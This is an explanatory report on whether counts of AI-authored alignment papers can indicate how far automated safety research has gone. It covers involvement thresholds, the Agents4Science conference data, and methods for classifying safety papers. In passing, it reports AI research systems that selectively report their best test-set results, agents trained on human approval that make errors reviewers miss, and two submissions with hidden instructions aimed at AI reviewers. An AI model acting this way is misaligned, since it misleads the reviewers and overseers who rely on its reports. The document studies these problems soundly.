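# Counting AI-authored alignment research papers as an indicator of automated safety research

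## What the count is meant to show

AI safety research studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. It includes computer security, methods for monitoring AI systems while they work, and alignment research, which deals with whether a system pursues what its developers or users intend. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* explains that alignment concerns a system's motives, not its competence or morality. An aligned system may still fail because it lacks the skill, and a system that helps a scammer run a phishing campaign is aligned with the scammer. A typical project measures how often a model shows one kind of failure, such as sycophancy (giving up a correct answer because the user believes a wrong one), and tests a training method that might reduce it.

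AI systems now do part of the research on making AI systems safe. This research is called automated safety research when AI systems do a large part of it. Most of it happens inside companies, so forecasters cannot directly observe how far it has gone. They look instead for an indicator, something they can observe and expect to change along with it. One candidate is the yearly number of AI-authored safety papers, meaning papers for which AI did most or all of the research and writing.

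### The case for handing the work over

The argument for automation begins with a shortage of people. According to Transformer, about 100 researchers worked full-time on catastrophic risks from AI when OpenAI introduced GPT-1 in 2018. By 2025 there were about 600, still a small fraction of all AI researchers. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith contrasts this shortage with the speed of the rest of the field. Capable AI systems help to build more capable ones, and this process could become very fast once AI does the labour. If making these systems safe still depends on human labour, Carlsmith expects people to run out of time, unless the problem turns out to need little labour or developers hold back.

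OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) gave a different reason. Current training methods rely on people judging what a model does, and people will not reliably judge systems much smarter than they are. OpenAI therefore planned to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and run it at scale. The team behind that plan has since broken up, but OpenAI still wants to have an AI researcher by March 2028 that can advance both deep learning and alignment, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) also presents automation as a way for safety research to keep pace as AI begins to build itself.

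Carlsmith also argues that an automated alignment researcher should be no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence. He thinks it is much easier, though he grants that this is open to dispute. He calls such a researcher an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), meaning AI labour that safely performs all the cognitive work of alignment research at or above the level of top human experts. If people could build an aligned superintelligence unaided, they could also build the MVP and use it to get there faster. If they can get only as far as the MVP unaided, automation is the remaining route.

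The price difference between AI and human researchers is already large. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built automated alignment researchers (AARs), AI agents that propose, run and refine experiments on an alignment problem. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model inference, while the team paid its human researchers $150 an hour.

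Whether the plan is good depends largely on whether people can tell good alignment research from bad. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) doubt that they can, even when the AI systems doing the research have no intention of sabotaging it. Nobody can safely test whether a powerful system would cause a disaster by giving it the chance, so researchers study proxies such as honesty tests and then judge what the results imply. Human judgement is systematically unreliable on such questions. An agent trained on human approval will tend to make the errors that reviewers miss, including some that no person would think to look for. For example, it might give a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Bowkis and colleagues add that a larger body of AI research makes it harder to spot errors that many studies share.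 On this view, the number of AI-authored papers could rise while the overall assessment of safety gets worse.

Carlsmith is more hopeful about alignment research that resembles ordinary experimental science, which people have a good record of evaluating. He expects more trouble with conceptual work, which people can check only by thinking about it further. He wants automated experimenters to improve the methods of checking before anyone relies on AI for conceptual work. *Why would AI companies use human level AI to do alignment* raises a simpler doubt about whether companies with human-level systems will use them for alignment at all, when they could use them to advance capabilities.

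### Running a procedure and doing research

In *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, divides automated safety work into two quite different activities, pipeline automation and research automation.

In pipeline automation, AI carries out a procedure that people designed. For example, people know how to write test questions that reveal a bad tendency in a model, and a language model can write thousands more like them. The procedures grow more elaborate over time, until agents build whole test environments and do the narrow conceptual work, while people guide them and check the results.

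In research automation, AI does the research itself, including choosing the ideas. Hobbhahn expects this to advance as AIs become able to manage longer projects. At 30 minutes, the projects would be well scoped and the AI's own ideas mostly useless. At four hours, its ideas would sometimes be useful, and at eight hours or more they would be pretty useful, even on loosely scoped projects. At the most advanced stage, an AI would run projects for months, make almost all the decisions and have ideas as good as a top researcher's.

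The evidence from 2026 puts current systems somewhere in between. Chen and colleagues' agents chose their own methods for reducing ten alignment failures, and starting them with a human researcher's idea did not improve the results. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), which studied agents creating new benchmarks, found that people still played a pivotal role, above all in coming up with ideas. These results are compatible because people had already decided what to measure in the first experiment, whereas deciding what to measure was the task in the second. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that no AI system disclosed so far sets its own research agenda.

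A count of papers responds very differently to the two kinds of automation. Research automation produces findings, which researchers write up as papers. A pipeline that generates a million test scenarios may result in no paper, or in a single paper by the people who built it. That paper would be AI-assisted, meaning that humans led the research and AI did some of the work.

### Why forecasters want a public sign

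In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) advise governments and funders to decide in advance which observable events should trigger a change in their plans. One of their examples is AI systems substantially automating more than 50 per cent of AI research.

The best evidence is private. It consists of the laboratories' internal productivity figures, records of code changes and analyses of how research gets done. Even an invited outsider can pass on only some of it. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), researchers from the nonprofit METR examined Anthropic's internal data, and the company then redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement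 carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, point out that little data exists on whether AI raises the productivity of safety teams as much as that of other teams. Safety research could fall behind simply because its progress is harder to measure. They propose 14 metrics, including staff surveys, automatic time-tracking and the division of spending between computing and salaries, and stress that no single metric suffices. A count of papers is not on their list. The RAND forecasting report calls outside observers' inferences about automation from indirect signals "far less reliable" than monitoring by the laboratories themselves. A paper count is an inference of this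 kind, but anyone can make one without a laboratory's permission.

### Papers as an indicator

A good indicator is easy to observe, changes with its target, and is hard to raise without a change in the target. Papers best meet the first criterion. They are public and dated, and many have passed a screening process that the person counting did not design.

That filter is peer review, in which other researchers in the field read a submission and advise on whether to accept it. A preprint is a paper that its authors post on a public server before review, or without it. The most prominent venues in machine learning are conferences. Workshops are smaller meetings held alongside a conference's main programme, or main track, and are usually less selective. In 2025, workshop reviewers accepted a paper by the AI Scientist, an autonomous research system. Journals publish throughout the year, often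 after several rounds of revision. A good deal of alignment work, including Hobbhahn's essay, appears only as forum posts, which readers vote and comment on without formal review.

The link between papers and the safety work they are meant to indicate is looser. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, wants observers to track empirical research, conceptual research and direct alignment work separately. Direct work makes a particular system more aligned, for instance by auditing its training data or supervising its training. It is engineering, and a laboratory could automate all of it without publishing a paper.

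Chen and colleagues' experiment shows that the count depends heavily on what one calls a paper. Before each training run, the agent wrote a "mini-paper" with an abstract, at least five references and a full description of its method, but no results. The agents working on a single alignment failure produced roughly 150 scored methods, so there must be about 1,500 mini-papers across the ten failures. None was submitted to a venue, and the whole project appears in the literature as one paper with three human authors.

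The same experiment shows how cheaply someone could inflate an unfiltered count of papers posted online. Five agents running for the full 48 hours at $4 an hour each cost $960 in inference, or about $6 for each of the 150 methods. A finished paper with results would cost more, and computing time for the experiments is extra, but the price is still low enough to make such a count easy to game.

### From papers to a number

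Any count of AI-authored safety papers rests on four decisions, and a formula keeps them apart:

N = Σ (A × S × V × w)

The sum runs over all papers in the period. A is 1 if AI's share of the work exceeds the involvement threshold, above which a paper counts as AI-authored, and 0 otherwise. S is 1 if the paper is safety research, and V is 1 if it passed the chosen venue filter, such as "posted anywhere in public" or "accepted at a main track". Both are otherwise 0. The quality weight w gives better papers more influence on the total; in a plain count it is 1 for every paper. The terms are multiplied, so a paper adds nothing to the total if A, S or V is 0.

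In practice, observers can count a paper only if its authors disclose AI's part in it or someone else detects it. The RAND forecasting report discloses that three language models did the primary drafting, while people gave direction, checked facts and revised. But its author list names four humans and no AI system, so a byline count, which includes only papers that name an AI system as an author, would leave it out.

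This example uses ten invented papers to show how much each counting decision matters. It assumes that research has five stages (choosing the idea, designing the experiment, running it, analysing the results and writing up) and that a panel has given each paper a quality weight between 0 and 1. The robustness papers among the ten test whether image classifiers withstand altered pictures, which some researchers regard as safety work and others as ordinary machine learning.

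| Paper | Stages done by AI | Subject | Venue | Weight | AI's part disclosed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Alignment | Workshop | 0.5 | Yes |
| 2 | 5 | Alignment | Preprint | 0.1 | Yes |
| 3 | 5 | Faster training | Main track | 1.0 | Yes |
| 4 | 4 | Robustness | Main track | 1.0 | No |
| 5 | 4 | Alignment | Forum post | 0.3 | Yes |
| 6 | 4 | Alignment | Preprint | 0.1 | No |
| 7 | 3 | Alignment | Workshop | 0.5 | Yes |
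| 8 | 3 | Robustness | Preprint | 0.1 | Yes |
| 9 | 1 | Alignment | Main track | 1.0 | Yes |
| 10 | 0 | Alignment | Journal | 1.0 | Nothing to disclose |

The baseline uses an involvement threshold of four stages, a definition of safety that includes robustness, papers from any public venue, and a weight of 1 for every paper. Each later row of the next table changes only one of these choices.

| Rule | Papers counted | N |
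|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 | 5 |
| Threshold of three stages | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 7 |
| Threshold of five stages | 1, 2 | 2 |
| Robustness excluded | 1, 2, 5, 6 | 4 |
| Peer-reviewed venues only | 1, 4 | 2 |
| Main tracks and journals only | 4 | 1 |
| Quality weights applied | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 | 2.0 |
| Disclosed papers only | 1, 2, 5 | 3 |

Combining changes widens the range further. Excluding robustness and counting only main tracks and journals gives a total of 0 for the same ten papers that gave 7 under the loosest threshold.

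Forecasters can use the same ingredients in three ways. One is to record a first event, the date on which a paper first meets all the conditions, which suits the question of whether AI can produce such a paper at all. A single paper can make this date wrong. In the example, paper 4 is the only AI-authored safety paper at a main track, but its authors did not disclose AI's part, so an observer would conclude that the event had not happened. Repeated submissions can produce the opposite error. If reviewers accept 5 per cent of weak submissions by chance, someone who sends in 20 has a 64 per cent chance of at least one acceptance (1 − 0.95²⁰).

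A yearly count depends less on any single paper, but it grows with the field. If 50 of 500 safety papers are AI-authored in one year and 100 of 2,000 a few years later, the count doubles while the share falls from 10 per cent to 5. The share of all safety papers is therefore closer to what a trigger like RAND's is meant to track, but measuring it requires classifying every safety paper, including those that people wrote. In the invented set, nine papers concern safety in the broad sense. Five of them, or 56 per cent, are AI-authored at the four-stage threshold, but an observer who relies on disclosure finds only three, or 33 per cent. A government that relied on disclosure and set its trigger at half of all safety papers would not know that the trigger had been met.

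## How much AI work makes a paper AI-authored

The first term of the formula, A, reduces the degree of AI involvement in a paper to a yes or a no. Hardly anyone would call a paper AI-authored because a language model corrected its punctuation. At the other extreme, a system can produce a paper that no person edits. The involvement threshold has to fall between these two cases, and where it should fall depends on what people still do at each step.

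### From copy-editing to no human edits

| What AI does | What people still contribute |
|---|---|
| Corrects the language | All of the research and the argument |
| Drafts the text | The ideas, the results and a check that the draft matches them |
| Writes the code | The design of the experiment and a check that the code measures the right thing |
| Runs the experiments | The question, a plan, and changes of course along the way |
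| Chooses the question | The broad field, a check of the findings and the decision to publish |
| Produces the whole paper, with no human edits | The system, its instructions and budget, and the choice of which papers to submit |

*The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to AI-assisted work in mathematics and machine learning, puts the fourth row at the top of its own scale. At that level, a researcher provides an idea and a plan, and an agent runs successive experiments without waiting for approval. The researcher reads its reports from time to time and adjusts the priorities. In *Credit Where Credit Is Due*, Caparelli Piochi grades AI as a tool, assistant, collaborator or autonomous discoverer, and considers the step from assistant to collaborator the important one. A collaborator generates the hypotheses and designs the experiments for a person to validate, whereas an assistant only suggests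 options and leaves the decision to a person.

A project can belong in several rows. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes a mathematics and search model, reports its developers' ratings of AI's autonomy on each of their own tasks, from 1 to 5. They rated running experiments at level 4, which means that AI plans, executes and repeats the work within objectives that people set. They rated designing the model's architecture at level 2.

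Researchers can also rate the same system very differently. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) places the AI Scientist-v2, which produced a paper that passed workshop review in 2025, at level 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, because people keep the authority to verify and accept its results. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) places it at level 4 on a similar scale, because the system uses the results of one experiment to decide on the next. The same survey found that 21 of the 24 systems it covered had at least one point where people enter the process. A threshold that allowed no human involvement would therefore leave very little to count.

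### The Agents4Science conference

Most journals and conferences forbid authors to name an AI system as a co-author. Agents4Science, an online conference that researchers from Stanford University and the company Together AI held on 22 October 2025, required it. According to Agents4Science's *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025* (2025), the usual rules encourage researchers to hide or play down AI's contribution, which makes that contribution hard to study. Under the conference's guidance to authors, AI should be the main contributor, like the sole first author of an ordinary paper, and should do the coding, figures and writing, while people could offer ideas, check outputs and give feedback. A paper built on a human idea could therefore qualify, but one that relied heavily on human laboratory work could not.

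*Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organisers received 315 submissions and rejected 62 as incomplete. Three AI reviewers, built on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, scored the remaining 253 from 1 to 6. Human experts then read the 79 papers with an average score of at least 4.0, without seeing the AI reviews. The organisers considered both sets of reviews and accepted 48 papers.

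Authors also had to grade AI's part in four stages of their research: developing the hypothesis, designing and implementing the experiments, analysing the data and interpreting the results, and writing the manuscript. There were four tiers:

- **A:** people did at least 95 per cent of the stage.
- **B:** people did 50 to 95 per cent.
- **C:** AI did 50 to 95 per cent.
- **D:** AI did at least 95 per cent.

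The most common pattern was D in all four stages, which authors reported for 23.3 per cent of submissions and 14.9 per cent of accepted papers. AI did most of the work in every stage (C or D throughout) in 56.7 per cent of submissions and 55.3 per cent of accepted papers. The number of AI-authored papers at this one conference therefore depends on the threshold:

| Involvement threshold | Complete submissions | Accepted papers |
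|---|---|---|
| AI did at least 95 per cent of every stage | about 59 | about 7 |
| AI did most of every stage | about 143 | about 26 |
| AI is the first author | 253 | 48 |

The loosest threshold gives 4.3 times as many papers as the strictest among submissions, and almost seven times as many among accepted papers. The percentages for accepted papers fit 7 and 26 out of 47 papers better than any whole numbers out of 48, so one paper's grades may be missing.

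Bianchi and colleagues take the fall from 23.3 to 14.9 per cent as a sign that better work tended to involve people more. The sample is too small to establish this confidently. About 12 per cent of the submissions with D throughout were accepted (7 of 59), against about 21 per cent of the rest (40 of 194). If AI's share of the work made no difference to acceptance, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in eight.

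People stayed most involved at the beginning of the research. An expert quoted on the science news site Scimex noted that authors chose D for the hypothesis in less than a third of submissions, for data analysis in almost half, and for writing in more than half. Since 23.3 per cent of submissions had D throughout, AI did nearly all of the other work in at least 70 per cent of the cases where it supplied nearly all of the hypothesis. If authorship were judged by the writing alone, more than 126 submissions would count as AI-authored at the 95 per cent level, over twice the 59 that meet it at every stage.

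The authors estimated these grades themselves. Nobody has defined what 60 per cent of a hypothesis is, so authors could be thinking of hours, decisions or words. The conference had also asked for AI-led work, which gave authors a reason to round AI's share up.

A paper graded D in every stage, which Bianchi and colleagues call "fully AI-driven", may still include some human work. D starts at 95 per cent AI work, so authors could choose it for the writing stage even if a person had rewritten one page in twenty. The number of accepted papers with no human work at all could therefore be lower than seven. Agents4Science's public database, *Paper Submissions*, lists the grades for each paper.

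### What the checks found

The organisers ran a program that searched the web for every reference in every submission. It matched all the references in 111 papers, about 44 per cent of submissions, and failed to match at least one in each of the other 142. The AI may have invented the unmatched references, although a web search can also miss a real source. Many of the human co-authors had evidently not checked the reference lists closely, so a human name on a paper is weak evidence that a person verified its contents. A separate program found two papers with hidden instructions meant to manipulate the AI reviewers, and the organisers accepted neither.

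The three AI reviewers often disagreed. Average scores were 2.30 from GPT-5, 3.0 from Claude and 4.23 from Gemini. Gemini's higher scores do not fully explain the disagreement, because the reviewers also ranked the papers differently. The average correlation between two reviewers was 0.48, so one reviewer's scores explain only about a quarter of the variation in another's. On the 79 papers that people also read, GPT-5 differed from the human score by 0.91 points on average, Claude by 1.09 and Gemini by 2.73. Gemini described one paper as "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that its experiments were incomplete or that it reported only favourable results.

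Two scores of 3 and one of 6 from the AI reviewers were enough to send a paper to the human experts. Different AI reviewers would have sent the experts a different set of papers, perhaps with a different mix of tiers. Risa Wechsler, an astrophysicist who helped review the submissions, told Science News that the papers she saw were technically correct but "neither interesting nor important" (*A conference just tested AI agents' ability to do science*).

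### Human work that the tiers miss

The four stages cover the making of one paper. They leave out the work of building the system beforehand and of choosing among its outputs afterwards. The AI Scientist is the best-documented example. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, describe how they arrived at the three papers that they submitted to a workshop in 2025. No person edited the papers, and their authors could fairly have chosen D for every stage. But at each step people selected what would go forward:

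| Submitted paper | Ideas generated | Experiments attempted | Drafts written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional regularisation | 25 (shared with the next row) | 8 | 24 |
| Label noise | 25 (shared with the row above) | 6 | 7 |
| Pest detection | 136 | 16 | 6 |
| Total | 161 | 30 | 37 |

The team had also given the system the workshop's theme, changed its instructions to get more practical ideas, and picked several real-world datasets for it to use.

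Yamada and colleagues argue that the selection saved money without changing what the system could do, because a full submission would have included the same three papers along with many worse ones. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), an earlier account of the experiment, compares the selection to a professor deciding which students' work is ready for review. It calls this "meta-selection" and does not regard it as intervention in the science.

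This is a fair defence of the claim that the system can produce such a paper, but a weaker one for counting the paper as AI work from start to finish, because a professor who makes that selection is doing part of the research. The selection also affects what one can infer about the system. The paper on compositional regularisation, which reviewers scored above the workshop's bar, was one of 24 drafts. If people pick the best of 24 without error, their choice will on average be better than 96 per cent of what the system writes (24 ÷ 25).

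It is unclear how strict the selection was, because the two accounts of it differ. According to Yamada and colleagues, the criteria were fit with the workshop's topic, working code that matched the idea, and correct formatting. According to the earlier account, people chose the best draft for its coherence and scientific quality, which is a much more demanding judgement. The accounts also differ on the number of practical ideas, with roughly 20 in the earlier one and 136 in the later one.

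Selection can also happen inside a system, where readers are even less likely to notice it. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two systems, the AI Scientist-v2 and Agent Laboratory. Both tended to report the experiments that scored best on the test data, even when their training or validation results were weak. Luo and colleagues then asked a language model to judge whether research had this or similar flaws. It was right 51 per cent of the time when it saw only the finished paper, which is about chance, and 74 per cent when it also saw the logs and code. Anyone who wants to know how much selection lies behind a paper will also need the records of the work.

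Developers draw the line for AI authorship in different places. Yamada and colleagues say two rival systems, Carl and Zochi, were less automated than theirs. People wrote the related-work sections of Carl's papers and edited other parts. For Zochi, they steered the experiments and made the figures. These differences are real, but the line Yamada and colleagues draw rules out the kinds of help their rivals gave and allows the kind they gave themselves.

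Human judgement can go unrecorded in much simpler projects too. Silvia Terragni, an engineer at Upwork, told Science News that she had described her company's problems to ChatGPT and asked it for paper ideas. One of its suggestions became one of the three top papers at Agents4Science. The paper's authors reported C or D for every stage, but ChatGPT's suggestion depended on Terragni's knowledge of which problems were worth describing.

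### Could contributor roles record AI work?

Many journals already ask authors who did what. A common form is the Contributor Role Taxonomy (CRediT), which divides the work on a paper into 14 roles, such as conceptualisation, methodology, software and validation. *Considering Contribution Statements in Visualization and HCI Research* (2026) cites an estimate that 22.5 per cent of the 2024 publications with full text in one large database, about 850,000 papers, included CRediT roles. If authors also reported the roles of AI systems this way, observers would have far more data than the records of a few special conferences provide.

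*Best practices in software citation* (2026) proposes a "Model Influence Statement", a voluntary form on which authors describe what AI models did, in CRediT's terms or their own words. They can answer "unknown" when they have no way to find out, for example, what data a company trained its model on.

If such a form were filled in for the paper on compositional regularisation, AI would receive the conceptualisation, methodology, software and writing roles, and the people who checked its code would receive the validation role. No role clearly covers reading 24 drafts and discarding 23 of them. The list also doesn't record how much each contributor did. If a person and an AI system share the software role, the person may have written one line of the code or nearly all of it.

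*Rethinking Publication* (2026) makes a related criticism, that CRediT identifies who contributed but gives no way to judge the level of the contribution. A routine variation on an old idea and an idea that overturns a consensus both count as conceptualisation.

CRediT could therefore supply a finer list of stages, but authors would still have to add the conference's four tiers and a separate entry for selection. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) is a possible model for that entry, since it treats generating a text, evaluating it and controlling the process as separate dimensions.

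### A graded scale or a single cut-off

Caparelli Piochi objects to forms with a single box for "AI used" because they treat a grammar check and an autonomous hypothesis generator alike. Counting only papers produced entirely by AI has the opposite fault, since a tiny human contribution can change a paper's category.

This nearly happened in mathematics. In January 2026 Kevin Barreto announced that Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, had solved one of the problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) recounts that some people believed for a time that the system had built on a person's mathematical observation. If it had, the result would have lost its "autonomous" label, even though the proof would have been the same. Barreto explained that nobody had given the system such a hint, and the mathematician Terence Tao vouched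 for the label.

The wiki that tracks AI work on Erdős's problems uses a looser rule, based on whether human involvement was "significant". According to figures in *From Solvers to Research* (2026), the wiki listed about 60 standalone AI results at the end of June 2026 and about twice as many collaborations between people and AI. These totals depend heavily on how contributors interpret "significant".

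A graded scale avoids the sudden jump but can make the total imprecise. If A in the formula could be a fraction, a paper with 70 per cent AI work would add 0.7 to the total. With each stage weighted equally, the published Agents4Science shares would allow any total from about 98 to about 238 for the 253 submissions, because the tiers are wide and people did at least half the work in one or more stages of 110 papers.

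Adding up the grades also loses information. Agents4Science gives each paper an autonomy score out of 12, which fits a scale of 0 points for A up to 3 for D. On that scale, a paper with a human hypothesis and nearly all AI work at the other three stages (A, D, D, D) scores 9, the same as a paper in which AI did most of the work at three stages and nearly all of it at the fourth (C, C, C, D). A high score also does not mean that a paper is good. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), which defines six levels of autonomy by how much people intervene, stresses that its levels do not measure scientific merit.

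Forecasters need a yes or no for each paper, but they can first grade how much of the work AI did and then apply a cut-off. If they record only the yes or no, they can't recover the grades later. *AiraXiv* (2026) reports that the organisers of ICAIS 2025, a conference on AI scientists, sorted its 114 submissions into 82 AI-generated and 32 human-written papers. Those totals don't show how many of the 82 would meet a stricter threshold.

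Entry rules also change from one conference to the next. CAISc 2026 builds on Agents4Science, and its *Call For Papers* admits papers with an AI system as primary author and also those where people did a significant portion of the work "with substantial AI support". Many AI-assisted papers would qualify under the second rule, so a rise in submissions from 2025 to 2026 could come entirely from the looser criteria. One improvement on the earlier form is that CAISc asks authors to say where and how people intervened, as well as what AI did.

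For a forecasting count, "AI did most of every stage" is a sensible main threshold. It excludes papers whose idea came mostly from people, but still counts a paper if someone corrected a sentence. The stricter 95 per cent count can be reported alongside it, since the two may grow at different rates. Authors should also state how many drafts they considered for the papers they submitted, which for the AI Scientist would be 37 drafts for three papers.

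## Which papers count as safety research

An AI-authored paper adds to the total only if it is also safety research, which is the term S in the formula. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), points out that AI safety has no authoritative journal and that the leading research repositories have no single category for it. ETO and everyone else who counts safety papers have therefore had to write their own definition and find a way to apply it to thousands of papers.

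### Keywords, clusters, classifiers and lists

The simplest method is a keyword search. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) took 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords from surveys of the two fields, then used a language model to discard irrelevant matches. Of the 6,442 papers left, 2,874 matched only safety keywords and counted as "pure" safety. Safety papers that matched even one ethics keyword went into a mixed group of 609. Keyword searches can return papers that use a word in a different sense ("alignment" can mean matching images to captions) and miss papers that use new vocabulary.

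Citation clusters avoid the vocabulary problem. Analysts group papers that cite one another and then look at what each group is about. CSET's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* takes this approach. The drawback is that a new line of work has few citation links at first, and AI-authored papers are all recent.

ETO trained a classifier instead. According to ETO's *Documentation*, its staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each as safety research or not. They then wrote 83 rough labelling rules, most of them based on words, phrases or dates, and trained a model on the labels these rules produced. Newer counts use a general-purpose language model and a written definition of safety research rather than training a classifier.

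Experts can also compile a list by hand. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), a project of Arb Research, sorts a year's work by research agenda. The lists for each agenda are short, with seven papers under tests for scheming (an AI pursuing a hidden goal while pretending to be aligned) and three under tests for self-replication. Shallow Review's *Methodology* warns that the same work can appear under several agendas, so adding up the entries would count some papers twice.

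### Published totals

ETO's first count, *The state of global AI safety research*, found about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022. Its *Still a drop in the bucket* found about 45,000 from 2018 to 2023. Both put safety at about 2 per cent of all AI research. ETO's newest figures, in *AI safety*, don't include an overall total, but they list 11,829 articles with American authors as 21 per cent of safety articles, which implies a total of about 56,000 from 2019 to 2024.

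Two counts from 2026 cover only conference main tracks. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, did the same for 55,794 papers from the three largest machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS.

| Count | Papers searched | Years | Safety papers | Safety share |
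|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | English-language AI research | 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 2% |
| ETO | English-language AI research | 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | about 2% |
| ETO | English-language AI research | 2019–2024 | about 56,000 (inferred) | not given |
| Silva | Ten conferences | 2020–2025 | 2,182 | 3.1% (6.4% in 2025) |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | Three conferences | 2019–2026, without NeurIPS 2026 | 2,328 | 4.2% (8.3% in 2026) |

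The LessWrong count includes only 215 safety papers from 2019 to 2023, about one for every 200 in ETO's total for nearly the same years. ETO searched far more venues and used a much broader definition. ETO's safety share for those years was about 2 per cent, compared with just under 1 per cent at the three conferences. The overall LessWrong figure of 4.2 per cent is higher because about nine in ten of the safety papers counted date from 2024 to 2026. A forecast about "the share of safety papers" means little without a stated definition, set of venues and range of years.

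The two conference counts agree well for 2025, at 6.4 and 6.1 per cent. This agreement confirms less than it seems to, because both counts had a language model read titles and abstracts and sorted papers into nearly the same four classes: safety, ethics, reliability and everything else. Silva calls the definitions of these classes the main design decision in her study.

### False positives when safety papers are rare

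Even an accurate classifier makes many mistakes when it searches for something rare. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 AI papers are about safety, in line with ETO's figure of 2 per cent. Suppose also, for illustration, that a classifier finds 90 per cent of the safety papers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest.

| | Safety papers | Other papers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 98 | 278 |
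| Not flagged | 20 | 9,702 | 9,722 |

Only 65 per cent of the flagged papers (180 of 278) are safety papers, and the count is 39 per cent too high. In general, the proportion of flagged papers that are correct, called precision, is

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

where p is the true safety share, r is the share of safety papers that the classifier finds (its recall), and f is the share of other papers that it wrongly flags. If p rises to 8.3 per cent, as at the three conferences in 2026, the same classifier reaches a precision of 89 per cent.

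The errors matter even more for a count of AI-authored papers. If AI wrote 10 per cent of the safety papers in this example and 30 per cent of the others, there would be 20 AI-authored safety papers, but the flagged set would contain about 47 AI-authored papers because 29 of the 98 false positives would be AI-authored.

ETO reports that its classifier had a precision of 73.1 per cent and a recall of 79.8 per cent on a validation set. Together with the other scores ETO published, these figures imply that about 31 per cent of that set was safety research, against about 2 per cent of the full literature. They also imply that the classifier wrongly flagged about 13 per cent of the other papers in the set. Its false-positive rate must be much lower across AI research as a whole, because it flags only about 2 per cent of those papers. Ordinary AI papers are presumably easier to rule out than the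 ones ETO chose for labelling.

The precision of ETO's total is therefore unknown. If the true safety share were 1 per cent and recall stayed near 80 per cent, only about 40 per cent of the flagged articles would actually be safety research. Reading random samples of both flagged and unflagged papers would address this. The unflagged sample has to be large, because in the example above a reader would go through about 490 unflagged papers for each missed safety paper.

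### Separating safety from general capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to draw the boundary of safety research by measurement. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score, which combined its results on knowledge and reasoning tests using the weights that best separated the models. They then checked how closely the ranking by this score matched the ranking on each safety benchmark.

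About half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked capability. The correlation with capability was 81 per cent for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and 82 per cent for a test of ethical knowledge. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another. On other safety benchmarks, more capable models were more sycophantic (a correlation of −67 per cent between capability and the safety score) and somewhat worse at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own rules (−28 to −43 per cent).

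A developer could train a larger model, see its TruthfulQA score rise and announce progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing and propose defining safety research as a set of goals that are empirically separable from general capability.

Later work shows that benchmarks can pass this test. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures a model's honesty separately from the accuracy of its beliefs, and *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) cites MASK's finding that honesty does not correlate with general capability.

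But the test is a poor rule for deciding which papers to count, because its result can depend on a benchmark's scoring method. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined R-Judge, a benchmark in which models judge whether records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe. Accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe records correlated at 0.71 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but the share of safe records judged correctly correlated at only 0.16. The second correlation was 0.85 on the first nine models, so the result also depends on which models are included.

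Benchmark labels don't help much either. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that those labelled with the same safety concept, such as refusal or bias, often ranked models quite differently. These benchmarks may still be well made, since a concept like bias may have several dimensions. A paper that presents a training method or a theory may have no benchmark at all.

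### Borderline papers

The next table applies three definitions to the kinds of paper people disagree about most. ETO counts research on making AI systems do what they are meant to do in real use, with few harmful side effects. Silva counts research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. The last column uses Ren and colleagues' test of separability. Where a definition does not mention a type of paper, the entry is an interpretation of that definition.

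| Type of paper | ETO | Silva | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Robustness of image classifiers | Yes | No, counted as reliability | Depends on the attack |
| Interpretability | Yes | Only for highly capable systems | Not tested |
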